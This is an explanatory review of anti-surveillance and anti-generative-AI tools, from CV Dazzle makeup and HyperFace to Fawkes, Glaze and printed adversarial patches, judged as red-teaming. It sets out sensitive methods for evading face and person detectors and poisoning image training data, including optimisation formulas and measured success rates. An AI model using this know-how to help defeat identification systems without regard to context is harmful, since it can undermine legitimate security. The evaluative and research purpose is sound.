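# Art and Protest Tools Against Face Recognition and Generative AI: What They Achieved and Whether They Work as Red-Teaming

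## What the tools attack, and what red-teaming means

Since 2010, artists, fashion designers, activists and university researchers have released tools that interfere with face recognition, which identifies people from photographs or video, and with generative AI, which produces new images, text or sound after training on large collections of existing work. The tools include make-up, patterned clothing, programs that alter a photograph or painting before its owner puts it online, and web pages full of junk text meant for the programs that gather training data. Most aim to protect someone, such as a protester in front of a camera or an illustrator whose style other people can now imitate with software. Some also aim to expose how the systems fail. This resembles red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses and get them repaired.

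The makers are a mixed group. Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* describes his master's thesis at New York University, which used make-up and hair styling against early face detectors. Designers sell clothing with patterns they advertise as protection from cameras. Activist engineers write traps for AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. But computer scientists did a good deal of the work commonly labelled "artists' tools", and the tools with the largest known audiences came from universities. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Fawkes, which alters portrait photographs, and later worked with artists on Glaze and Nightshade, which alter artworks to disrupt what a model learns from them. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). *Adversarial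 Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports over a million downloads for the tools that protect artworks.

### From a camera frame to a name

In everyday speech, "face recognition" means a chain of programs. *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on a photo filter meant to prevent recognition, divides the chain into detection, alignment and feature extraction. A trick that defeats one of these steps may not affect another.

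First, a detection program searches the picture for faces and marks the region around each one. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) names MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading detectors. Both are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that training adjusts. An alignment step then rotates and crops the region so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. Next, another neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Its developers train it to give nearby embeddings to photographs of the same person and distant ones to photographs of different people.

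*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives typical sizes for each stage: about two million pixel values in a surveillance scene, five landmark points on the face, 12,544 pixels (112 by 112) in the aligned crop, 512 numbers in the embedding, and one similarity score at the end.

If detection fails, the later steps have no face to work on. Harvey stresses this, and also that detection and recognition are different algorithms with different weaknesses. Detection also matters a great deal in ordinary use. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42% of a system's overall performance to detection and a further 6% to alignment.

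To judge whether two photographs show the same person, the system compares their embeddings, usually by cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the embedding of the new photograph and y the stored one. The term x · y is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions in which the two embeddings point. The operator then sets a threshold for a match. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance framework that checks live video against a list of enrolled people, counts a score above 0.35 as a match, a value its developers chose by experiment. Other systems measure distance instead of similarity, so a match is a score below the threshold.

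A small example shows what a tool has to achieve. It uses invented embeddings of three numbers instead of 512, and a threshold of 0.35 from a working system. The stored embedding is (2, 1, 2).

| New photograph | Embedding | Similarity to the stored photograph | Decision at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | (2, 2, 1) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 | Match |
| Slightly altered | (2, 2, −1) | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 | Match |
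| More strongly altered | (2, 2, −2) | 2 / (3 × 3.46) = 0.19 | No match |

The slight alteration halves the similarity, but the system still identifies the person. A claim that a garment or filter "lowers the recognition score" is therefore meaningless unless the threshold is given. The operator can also change the threshold. Lowering it to 0.15 would make all three photographs match, but it would also produce more false matches with strangers.

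Many systems search a whole collection of faces for the best match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues model large-scale recognition as a system that returns the identity of the stored photograph with the nearest embedding. Because this model has no threshold, lowering the score to 0.19 would hide someone only if another person's photograph scored higher. Such searches are fast once the embeddings exist. With one well-known network, *CipherFace* reports about 1.6 seconds for detection, alignment and embedding, but more than 1,300 comparisons per second afterwards.

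### How an image generator picks up a style

The tools for artworks mostly target latent diffusion models, the design behind the openly available image generator Stable Diffusion. These models have two main parts, an autoencoder and a denoiser.

The autoencoder contains an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into an image. Once this pair works, the training program can train the denoiser. It takes an image with its caption, encodes the image, and mixes random noise into the latent. The denoiser receives the noisy latent and the caption, and predicts the noise. If ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the prediction, the error is ‖ε − ε̂‖², and the program adjusts the denoiser's settings to reduce the error. After training on a large number of captioned images, the denoiser makes predictions that depend on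 the caption as well as the noisy latent.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the user's prompt, and passes the final latent to the decoder.

Style mimicry, or copying a particular artist's style, takes far less data than training the base model, since that model can already draw a shoe or an astronaut. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small set of new examples, which is enough to change how it draws everything else. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 images per artist, using a ready-made script, and then asked for pictures of subjects they chose. Nobody has a good formula for style, so they count an attempt as successful when a human observer would say that the new image has the artist's style.

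A protective change to an artwork can target either the model's encoder or its denoiser. Glaze and a similar tool called Mist target the encoder, so that the artwork's latent resembles that of a picture in another style. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to prevent fake images of real people, targets the denoiser and increases its prediction error.

### Who moves first

Evasion means changing what a finished model receives, such as a face or a garment, so that the model makes an error when it is used. Data poisoning means changing material that a model will later train on or match against, so that it learns or stores something wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction in its official taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to the period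 after deployment.

A person who walks past a camera in heavy make-up alters x, while a person who alters portraits before posting them alters y, provided that a company copies those portraits into its database. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the match is calculated the same way in both cases. The cases differ in who can still respond afterwards.

In evasion, the model is already deployed when the wearer chooses a design, so the wearer can try one, see it fail and try another while the same software keeps running. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that this order favours the person who alters the input, because the operator has to commit to a defence before seeing the attack. The advantage is real, but I would call it temporary in practice, because the wearer has to start again when the operator installs a new detector.

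Poisoning requires the defender to act first. Once a company has copied a photograph, the owner can no longer change the alteration, but the company can choose its method years later, including methods that didn't exist when the owner uploaded the photograph. The company doesn't even need to train a new network, because it can run the old photographs through a better existing embedding network. The old photographs remain useful because faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise that person at 30. Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about art, where the artist publishes first and the forger picks the fine-tuning procedure afterwards.

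Security papers generally call whoever alters the data "the attacker" and the model's owner "the defender", even when the attacker is a private person hiding from a company. "Tool user" and "model trainer" are less confusing names.

### Budgets, surrogates and transfer

Most of the software tools use perturbations, small computed changes that mislead a model while people notice little or nothing. A cloak is a perturbation that someone adds to a photograph or artwork before publishing it.

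The perturbation budget is the largest change that the tool's maker allows. Vassilev and colleagues mention three common ways to measure it: the number of pixels that change (written ℓ0), the overall size of the change across the image (ℓ2) and the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞). Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8, for example, a pixel with brightness 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A larger budget generally makes the perturbation more effective but also makes the damage easier to see, which is a serious problem for somebody who sells pictures. Make-up and clothing can be as conspicuous as the wearer will tolerate, but they have to keep working as the angle, distance and light change.

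Finding a good perturbation is easiest with full access to the model, which security researchers call white-box access. The tool can then calculate how each pixel affects the output. One standard method, projected gradient descent, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. In the face example, the error would be the distance between the new embedding and the stored one.

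The makers of public tools rarely have that access, because police forces and social media companies do not share their models. Anyone who can submit images and see the results can use trial and error instead, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, but a pedestrian cannot do this with a street camera. Makers therefore compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope that it also works on the unknown target. Success on a different model is called transfer.

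Perturbations transfer surprisingly often, and researchers can only partly explain why. Several studies in the NIST taxonomy found that models with the same task learn overlapping boundaries between categories, even when their designs differ. Others found that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the surrogate is. Some researchers compute a perturbation against several surrogates at once to make transfer more likely. It may still fail on a particular commercial system, so a high success rate on the surrogate is weak evidence until somebody tests the product itself. Poisoning is harder still, because the perturbation has to transfer to models that do not exist yet.

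### What counts as red-teaming

Red-teaming came to AI from computer security, where a red team plays the adversary so that defenders can improve. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and adds that the work often takes place under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. A 2023 US executive order uses the same wording. The longer passage from the order in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes red-teaming as work for dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods to look for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour and openings for misuse.

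The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) puts more emphasis on what happens after weaknesses are found. It defines the purpose of red-teaming as finding weaknesses from an attacker's point of view and then hardening the system against them, and it sets out 15 steps, from the first decision to a follow-up after repairs. The guide covers systems built around large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but most of its procedure for records, reports and repairs would also apply to other systems.

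The sources differ on whether red-teaming requires the developer's consent. Under NIST's definition, developers often cooperate, which leaves room for outsiders. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) applies the norms of computer security to AI testing, so the red team and the organisation that owns the system agree on goals, rules and reporting duties beforehand. Even "public red teaming", as defined in *Reality Check* (2025), means that members of the public test a system under controlled or challenge conditions. A cloak published on a website without notice to any developer fits neither of these last two descriptions.

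AI red-teaming has no settled standard. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on scope, structure and assessment criteria, and a worry that some exercises are mostly for show. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project to develop a technical specification, whose planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings (ISO/IEC, 2025).

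Outsiders can also do the things that make red-teaming worthwhile, so judging the tools on those is more informative than requiring an agreement, which would exclude nearly every public tool by definition. Five tests follow from the definitions and procedures above.

1. Is there a specified target? The tester should name the system, preferably the version, and the step under attack. Harvey demands as much of journalists, and would dismiss any article on the subject that fails to name a specific algorithm.

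2. Is there a recorded method? Someone else should be able to repeat the attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants records for exactly this purpose, so that the developer can replay the attack once a repair is in place.

3. Is there a measured result? One striking demonstration is not enough. For face recognition, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues count how often the system misidentifies new, unaltered photographs of a person whose online pictures carry the perturbation, and average the rate over 20 people. For style mimicry, Hönig and colleagues ask human judges to compare pairs of images, because earlier work found automatic scores unreliable.

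4. Does a report reach someone able to fix the fault? Under the rules that Sinha and colleagues recommend, the red team has to demonstrate the weakness and argue for its seriousness, and the system's owner has to work on a remedy. This is an awkward test for protective tools. A person who hides from a camera loses the hiding place when the operator repairs the software, so the tool's maker may have good reason to keep quiet. Reports also travel badly between companies. OpenAI patched a flaw that let outsiders extract training data after researchers disclosed it, yet Google later released models with the same flaw.

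5. Is there a retest? The Japanese guide advises checking the repair, if necessary by red-teaming again, and repeating the exercise periodically once the system is in use. For image models the answer may well be that the fault is still there. Researchers have studied small perturbations against image classifiers for over a decade, and Sinha and colleagues see little progress on robustness in that time. They advise treating such weaknesses as unpatchable for now and putting other safeguards around the model.

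## 2010–2016: makeup and masks against early face detectors

Harvey's *CV Dazzle* began in 2010 as an attack on one face detector. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) had described the detector, which was fast enough for live video on an ordinary computer. By the time of Harvey's thesis, it was the most popular face detector. OpenCV, a free library of image-processing software, included several versions, so anyone could examine it on their own computer.

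### How the Viola-Jones detector works

The detector scans a greyscale picture with a square window that starts at 24 by 24 pixels. After each pass over the whole picture, the window grows by a fixed step so that it can frame larger faces too. At each position, the program checks whether the window contains a face.

It does this by comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In the simplest case, it subtracts the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle from the sum in the rectangle next to it. A window of this size allows about 160,000 such comparisons, far too many to run on every window. Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), a fuller account of the system, describes a training program that selects the useful ones using 4,916 photographs of faces and 9,500 pictures without any. The program first picked a comparison between a wide rectangle over the eyes and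 one over the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. It then picked a comparison between the eyes and the bridge of the nose, which is usually lighter.

Each comparison produces a vote:

h(x) = 1 if p·f(x) < p·θ, and 0 otherwise

Here f(x) is the difference in brightness in window x, θ is a threshold, and p is +1 or −1, depending on which rectangle should be darker. A vote of 1 means "face". Even the best single comparisons are wrong 10% to 30% of the time, so the program gives each vote a weight, adds the weighted votes and checks whether the total is high enough.

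Nearly all windows contain no face, so the program saves time by dividing the comparisons into stages, which Viola and Jones call a cascade. It drops a window as soon as the window fails a stage. The first stage has only two comparisons, but it discards about half of the windows without faces and keeps almost every window with one. The second stage has ten comparisons, and later stages have more. The 2004 detector had 38 stages and 6,060 comparisons, but it made only eight comparisons per window on average. The OpenCV versions that Harvey attacked had around 20 to 25 stages.

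If a stage keeps a share d of the faces that reach it, the share that gets through the whole cascade is the product of these numbers:

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ

A detector with ten stages that each keep 99% of faces finds about 90% of them (0.99¹⁰). If each stage also keeps 30% of the windows without a face, only about six in a million of those windows pass all ten (0.3¹⁰).

This arrangement helps someone who wants to hide, because a face has to pass every stage and a disguise only has to make it fail one. But many slightly different windows fit the same face, and the disguise has to work in almost all of them. Viola and Jones reported that even when nobody was trying to fool their detector, it failed on heads tilted by more than about 15 degrees, faces lit strongly from behind, and faces with covered eyes. Covering the mouth usually made no difference.

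### Reversing the contrasts

Harvey used a genetic algorithm to find out what the detector responds to. The algorithm started with many candidate images, kept the ones the detector rated most highly as faces, combined and altered them, and repeated. From the resulting images, Harvey concluded that the detector relied heavily on dark areas around the eyes, symmetry, the bridge of the nose and the shadow beneath it.

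The makeup and hair reverse those patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one comparison requires the cheeks to be at least 20 units brighter than the eyes. On a bare face the cheeks average 150 and the eye region 90, a difference of 60, so the vote is for a face. Dark paint lowers the cheeks to 80, and a lock of pale hair across the eyes raises that region to 120. The difference is now −40, so the vote is against a face. Other comparisons in the stage can outvote this one, which is why Harvey's designs change several parts of the face at once. He advised people to put dark colours on light skin and light colours on dark skin, cover part of the nose bridge and at least one eye, break up the oval outline of the head, and make the two sides of the face different. Ordinary makeup can make a face easier to detect because it emphasises the features that the detector uses.

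Harvey tested five looks against four of OpenCV's detection profiles, which are ready-trained versions of the cascade. Three are for faces seen from the front and one is for faces seen from the side. The looks blocked detection in 19 of 20 cases, and the exception was Look 1 on the side-view profile. Harvey published the code so that others could repeat the test on the photographs. The code's settings make the test fairly demanding, because the window grows by only 5% per step, compared with 25% in Viola and Jones's experiments, which gives the detector more chances to find the face.

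The table would be more convincing with photographs of the same models without makeup, in the same pose and light. Viola and Jones's own detector found between 76% and 94% of the 507 faces in a standard test set, depending on how many false alarms they accepted, so a miss doesn't prove that the makeup worked. The doubt is greatest for the side-view profile, because Harvey compares the pose in the pictures to a passport photograph, and a side-view detector might easily miss a bare face in that pose. The makeup may therefore have played no part in four of the 19 successes. The other 15, all on the frontal profiles, are better evidence, but each is only one result for one look. Without repeated photographs at other angles, distances and light levels, nobody can use the table to calculate a success rate for a person walking down a street.

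Harvey acknowledges most of these limits. The looks were for still, two-dimensional images in visible light, and only for the Viola-Jones detector. Overhead or more direct light moves the shadows on a face and can change the result. He says security companies abandoned the detector between about 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 he has advised against using the five original looks.

An independent test from that year supports the advice. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, uploaded photographs to Facebook from test accounts and recorded whether its detector found the faces. The detector found the face in their example CV Dazzle picture, though it missed some others. It also found 96% of faces with sunglasses and 91% of faces partly covered by hair, though only 33 photographs showed the latter. Scarves worked better, with detection rates of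 88% in one collection and 57% in another where the scarf usually covered the nose too. In edited photographs, a thick white bar across the eyes hid nearly every face, while a black bar left about a fifth detectable. Wilber and colleagues suspect that the white bar removes the dark shadows around the eyes, which detectors rely on. If so, Harvey's basic idea still worked to some extent against a newer detector, even though his particular designs were no longer dependable.

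### Why people confused detection with recognition

Face recognition cannot start until a detector has found a face, so a disguise that defeats detection also prevents recognition. Wilber and colleagues give another reason to attack detection. When Facebook found a face it could not name, it could ask the uploader's friends who it was, so a disguise that defeated only recognition might lead a friend to identify the wearer.

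A disguise against detection is also less useful when a person, rather than software, finds the face. Police often crop a suspect's face from a photograph and search a database with the crop, according to experts in Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*. Cropping by hand replaces automatic detection, so makeup that hid someone from an automatic camera at a march would then have to defeat recognition as well, which the original looks were not designed to do.

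Harvey's early publicity probably contributed to the confusion. At the 2010 thesis show, he described CV Dazzle as a way to prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition", which is defensible but easy to read as three separate promises. Ten years later, Biometric Update's *fashion and makeup designed to throw off biometric algorithms* repeated a description of the project as an "open-source anti-facial recognition toolkit".

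Makeup tips for evading face recognition spread online in 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Martayla Poellinitz, a makeup artist in Pittsburgh, fooled an iPhone's face unlock on the fifth attempt, after adding stick-on gems. A reporter for Vice (2020) had also managed to stay locked out. But fooling a phone is a poor test of whether makeup works against police surveillance. Apple's system reportedly measures depth, and it only has to check whether the person in front of it is the phone's owner. If the match is uncertain, it can refuse and ask for a passcode. A police search can return the nearest matches from a whole database for an investigator to look through.

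Harvey tried to correct misconceptions about CV Dazzle. *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), an archived version of his project site, said that testing a look on a phone proved nothing and that the useful question was "does design X work against algorithm Y?" It also advised against copying the published looks or posting new ones on social media, since developers had probably trained newer detectors on such pictures. Even so, Digital Trends misread one of Harvey's tweets about the project and had to correct its article. He told protesters they could "just wear a mask now."

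People kept using the makeup anyway. The Dazzle Club, a collective in London, wore it between 2019 and 2021 to protest against the city's cameras, and tutorials spread again in 2025 during protests against immigration raids in the United States. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* answers "Probably not". It also warns that bright face paint makes the wearer easy for police to pick out in a crowd, and that the chemicals in tear gas and pepper spray cling to makeup and are harder to wash off. Conspicuous makeup suited the Dazzle Club, which wanted to draw attention to the cameras, but a plain mask and sunglasses are better for a protester who needs to go unidentified.

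### The 2020 looks and later tests

In 2020 Harvey made two new designs, Looks 6 and 7, for the exhibition *Designs for Different Futures*. Unlike the older looks, he says, these are meant to break recognition by neural networks, by disturbing the geometric relationships between parts of the face. He recommends them over the older looks but publishes no table of results for them, only a brief mention of tests with 3D rendering. The evidence for the two looks is therefore limited to Harvey's own statements and experiments with other people's makeup. He later told Communications of the ACM that he was no longer developing CV Dazzle.

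The most encouraging of those experiments comes from Nitzan Guetta and other researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, whose software calculates where to put natural-looking makeup. In a test with two cameras, the recognition system identified a person without makeup in 47.57% of video frames. Random makeup reduced the figure to 33.73%, and the calculated makeup reduced it to 1.22%. The bare face and the random makeup are controls that Harvey's table lacks, and they show that most of the reduction came from where the makeup was placed. So makeup can defeat neural networks, at least when a program designs it for a known type of model. We can learn little from this about designs that people copy from videos.

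Makeup designed without such calculations has a weaker record. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, compared 500 pairs of photographs, half with painted faces and half with tattooed ones. They found that the designs affected both detection and recognition, especially when they covered much of the face. But Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, show a commercial service detecting faces in a CV Dazzle picture and under several other kinds of face paint. They give example images but no success rates.

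The broadest comparison is *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* by Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026). Six product designers proposed 120 disguises without being told how the software works, and the researchers tried 50 of them on themselves in 2021. Most of the makeup failed, but one geometric pattern worked. Every successful disguise hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, the same areas Harvey had singled out a decade earlier for a different kind of program.

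They then asked 39 people to walk towards a camera in various disguises, including snoods (tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled up over the face) and dusty safety goggles. In January 2024 they ran newer recognition models on the same videos. The table gives the share of people the software identified correctly.

| Disguise | White participants (22), 2023 → 2024 | Brown participants (9), 2023 → 2024 | Black participants (8), 2023 → 2024 |
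|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |
| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |

Each figure comes from the software configuration that did best on that disguise, so a real operator with only one configuration would probably do worse. The groups are small, and the software only had to choose among 39 people. Still, the change within about a year is striking. It also weakens the wearer's usual advantage of seeing the system before choosing a disguise, because an operator with stored video can wait for a better model and run the search again.

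### Decoys, borrowed faces and infrared light

At the end of 2016, Harvey presented HyperFace, a fabric pattern full of rough arrangements of eyes, noses and mouths. It gives a detector many false faces to find instead of hiding the real one. It predates most of the printed patterns that researchers computed to fool neural networks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey of such methods, describes the hope that enough people wearing the same patterned scarf would overload a surveillance system.

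Published success rates are hard to find, and the Viola-Jones design gives some reason to doubt that HyperFace works. The detector classifies each window of the image separately, so a false face on a scarf doesn't stop it from finding the real face above. The decoys could still waste computing time, or crowd out the real face in a system that processes only a few faces per frame. Viola and Jones's program also merged overlapping detections by averaging their corners, so a decoy close to the chin might pull the crop off centre. Whether any of these effects occurs depends on the rest of the system.

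For his URME project, Leo Selvaggio made realistic resin masks of his own face so that recognition software would identify anyone wearing one as him. If the masks work, he appears to be in many places at once, and a record of his movements becomes useless. The project relies on the software detecting a face, which CV Dazzle tries to prevent. The closest test in Petrelli and colleagues' study is of a headgear concept that projected another person's face onto the wearer. It failed, but a solid mask is very different. Petrelli and colleagues also point out that some systems check for blinking or natural skin texture, which could catch a mask at a passport gate.

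For *Facial Weaponization Suite*, the artist Zach Blas combined facial data from groups of people in workshops and turned the result into lumpy masks without recognisable features. The masks are collective because each one combines many faces and a group can wear the same design. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Contesting Capture Technology with Anti-Facial Recognition Masks* connects masks of this type with "opacity", a term from the poet Édouard Glissant that it uses for a refusal to be readable by information systems. Any opaque covering over the whole face, including a paper bag, should defeat most face detectors. Blas's contribution is political, so a detection rate would not be a good measure of it.

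Isao Echizen and other engineers built the best-known infrared device, the Privacy Visor. These glasses have lamps that emit infrared light, which is invisible to people but shows up on many digital cameras. In a photograph, the light washes out the area around the eyes. Wilber and colleagues found that Facebook still detected the face in their example picture, though again not in every picture they tried. Petrelli and colleagues also built infrared glasses, but these failed in daylight with one of their cameras, probably because many cameras filter out infrared light during the day. Ultraviolet lamps worked better, but the glasses were bulky and trailed wires, so the researchers used a lighter pair with visible light for the test with 39 people. Turning that light on lowered the identification rate from 73% to 59% for white participants and made no difference for the others.

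### The criticism of hiding as resistance

The main academic objection to these disguises would apply even if they all worked. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance and communication, made it in a 2015 article, "The Right to Hide? Anti-Surveillance Camouflage and the Aestheticization of Resistance". According to the National Communication Association's summary for general readers, *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015), Monahan argues that CV Dazzle and URME accept surveillance as inevitable and leave each person to find a way around it. Monahan thinks Harvey's early comparison with animal camouflage makes this worse, because it implies that people who fail to adapt become prey and perhaps deserve it.

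Monahan's other main point is that only some people can safely play with being unreadable. The published photographs show white models in what Monahan calls "tribal-themed face paint". They can look deviant for a while and then wash it off, but people whom the police already treat as suspicious do not have that option. There is therefore no universal "we" under surveillance. Monahan wants artists to start with practices that create inequality, such as heavier police monitoring of urban youth or checks on what welfare recipients buy, and prefers projects that expose institutions or help people act together. In slides for a later talk, *Confronting Privilege in Resistance* (2019), Monahan applies the same test to Blas's masks, asking whether a work can "transform systems of oppression". In *Now You See It* (2021), Os Keyes more bluntly calls anti-surveillance makeup a fashion statement "masquerading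 as effectual tech resistance".

Harvey replies that this criticism discourages people from experimenting with systems that they are otherwise expected to accept without question. He argues that individual and collective resistance do not compete, and that shared interests can grow into collective action. He wants legal measures as well as technical ones. The workshops and makeup parties that grew out of the project support his argument, as do the Dazzle Club's group protests.

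Harvey's reply to the charge of individualism is convincing. A makeup workshop can teach people that recognition software has weak points, and it doesn't stop them from campaigning for a law. His reply on unequal risk is weaker. Conspicuous makeup is more dangerous for a protester whom the police already watch closely, and a disguise can also work better for some people than for others. In Petrelli and colleagues' 2023 test, a hat that flooded the face with white light reduced identification to 55% for white participants, but only to 75% for Black participants, perhaps because the light made their features easier to see. The samples were too small to be conclusive, but the results fit Monahan's point that a single disguise does not protect everyone equally.

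Monahan was too quick to accept that the technology worked. The 2015 summary states that Harvey's designs make recognition systems "ineffective at identifying people in public", which is far more than a test of five looks on still photographs can show. Harvey has since moved closer to the kind of work Monahan recommended. He told Communications of the ACM that his newer projects include Exposing.ai, which investigates the supply of data behind biometric surveillance, and VFRAME, which develops computer vision tools for human rights research.

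## 2016–2026: printed patterns and clothing against neural networks

Harvey worked out by experiment which parts of a face a detector relied on, and then covered or repainted them. From 2016, researchers automated this work with programs that adjust the colours of a printable pattern until a neural network makes the error they want. These patterns tend to look like bright noise or a smeared photograph. People have put them on spectacle frames, cardboard, T-shirts and knitwear.

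The patterns attack either face recognisers or person detectors, and sellers often confuse the two. A person detector only finds human figures and draws a box around each one, for example to set off an intruder alarm. Most patterned clothing attacks person detectors. A shirt that fools a person detector has no effect on a system that searches the whole picture for faces directly.

### How a program designs a pattern

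The program adjusts the pixels step by step, as software that alters photographs does, but a printed pattern has to make larger changes. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face recognisers with digital changes that averaged only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, enough to hide such small changes. Programs for physical patterns therefore limit the area of the changes instead of their strength, using any printable colour but only on the frames of the glasses or the front of the shirt.

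The pattern also has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. The program pastes it into many photographs or video frames, varies it at random each time, and lowers the average score over all of them. The details differ between papers, but the quantity to minimise is roughly:

average of f(xᵢ, t(δ)) + α·N(δ) + β·V(δ)

Here δ is the pattern, xᵢ is a training picture, and t is a random change that imitates real conditions, such as a slight rotation or dimmer light. The function f is the score that the designer wants to lower. N is high if the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. V is high if neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which cameras capture badly. The weights α and β set the importance of printability and smoothness.

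For a face recogniser, f can be the probability that the network assigns to the wearer's name. For a person detector, f depends on the detector's design. Most of the early experiments attacked YOLOv2, one of a family of fast detectors called YOLO ("you only look once"). It divides a picture of 416 by 416 pixels into a 13-by-13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 845 in all. Each box has a score for whether it contains any object and a score for each type of object, such as a person or a dog. Several boxes usually fit the same person, and the detector can still find the wearer if the pattern suppresses only one of them, so f is the highest score among them.

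Averaging stops the program from choosing a pattern that works in only one view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reports a person whenever the score is above 0.4. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 on a flat shirt but leaves it at 0.90 when the cloth folds, an average of 0.475. Pattern B lowers it to 0.35 on the flat shirt and 0.38 on the folded one, an average of 0.365. The program selects B, which hides the wearer in both cases, although A would look more impressive in a demonstration with a flat shirt.

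Folds in clothing are hard to imitate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people walking in a shirt with a chequerboard print and tracked how the corners of the squares moved. They used these movements to fit a thin plate spline, a formula that smoothly bends a flat image so that chosen points land in new places, and crumpled the pattern with it during design. They also compared 960 colours on screen with the same colours printed on a shirt, so that the program could predict how the ink would look.

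### Glasses, a hat and makeup against face recognisers

Sharif and colleagues had full access to the face recognisers they attacked with printed spectacle frames. They adapted an existing network to recognise ten people in one version and 143 in another, including three of the researchers. Those three posed at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room with no outside windows. Without the frames, the software identified them in every picture. With the frames, which cost about 22 cents to print, it misidentified them in 80% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the wearer and the network.

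The 80% figure is for the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the smaller network's training pictures. The standard frames never fooled that network when he wore them, perhaps because it had learned to associate glasses with his name. He needed a larger pair that covered 10% of the picture instead of about 6%.

Passing for a chosen person was harder. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his pictures, but in only 48% when the researchers required a confidence of at least 85%. Two of the six impersonation attempts worked only about one time in six. Even simple dodging can harm a third party, because a network that must output a name will output someone else's. Sharif and colleagues suggest that people who want privacy may prefer to avoid detection altogether, so that suspicion doesn't fall on a stranger.

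Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko moved the pattern to the forehead with AdvHat (2019), a printed paper sticker on a hat. They designed it against ArcFace, a public face recogniser that they could inspect, and reported that it also worked on other recognisers.

Guetta's group put its computed makeup through a harder test, and it prevented recognition almost completely. The target was again ArcFace, but the researchers treated it as a system they couldn't inspect and calculated the makeup on a surrogate model. Twenty people wore it, at several angles and in different light. The makeup also looks natural, which is a great advantage over bright glasses if a guard is watching. The result is the best evidence among these examples that a physical disguise can transfer to a system it wasn't calculated on, although it covers only one target, a well-known public model.

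### Cardboard and cloth against person detectors

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patterned square about 40 centimetres wide that people could hold in front of their bodies to avoid detection by YOLOv2. They had full access to the detector. When they pasted the pattern into test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before. Any large object in front of a person might cause some misses, so they also tested a square of random noise, and the detector still found 87%.

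The best pattern lowered the score for the presence of any object. A version that lowered only the "person" score was much weaker, and the detector still found 78% of people. When the researchers lowered both scores together, one pattern resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. They also filmed a printed copy of their best pattern but didn't measure its success rate. It seemed to work well as long as the holder kept it in the right position.

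It is harder to make a pattern work on clothing than on cardboard. When Xu and colleagues used Thys and colleagues' method to make a pattern for a T-shirt, it hid a walking person from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. Their own shirt, designed with the spline, worked in 57% of frames, and a version designed without it worked in 37%. Against another person detector, Faster R-CNN, their best shirt worked in 47% of frames. They had full access to both detectors.

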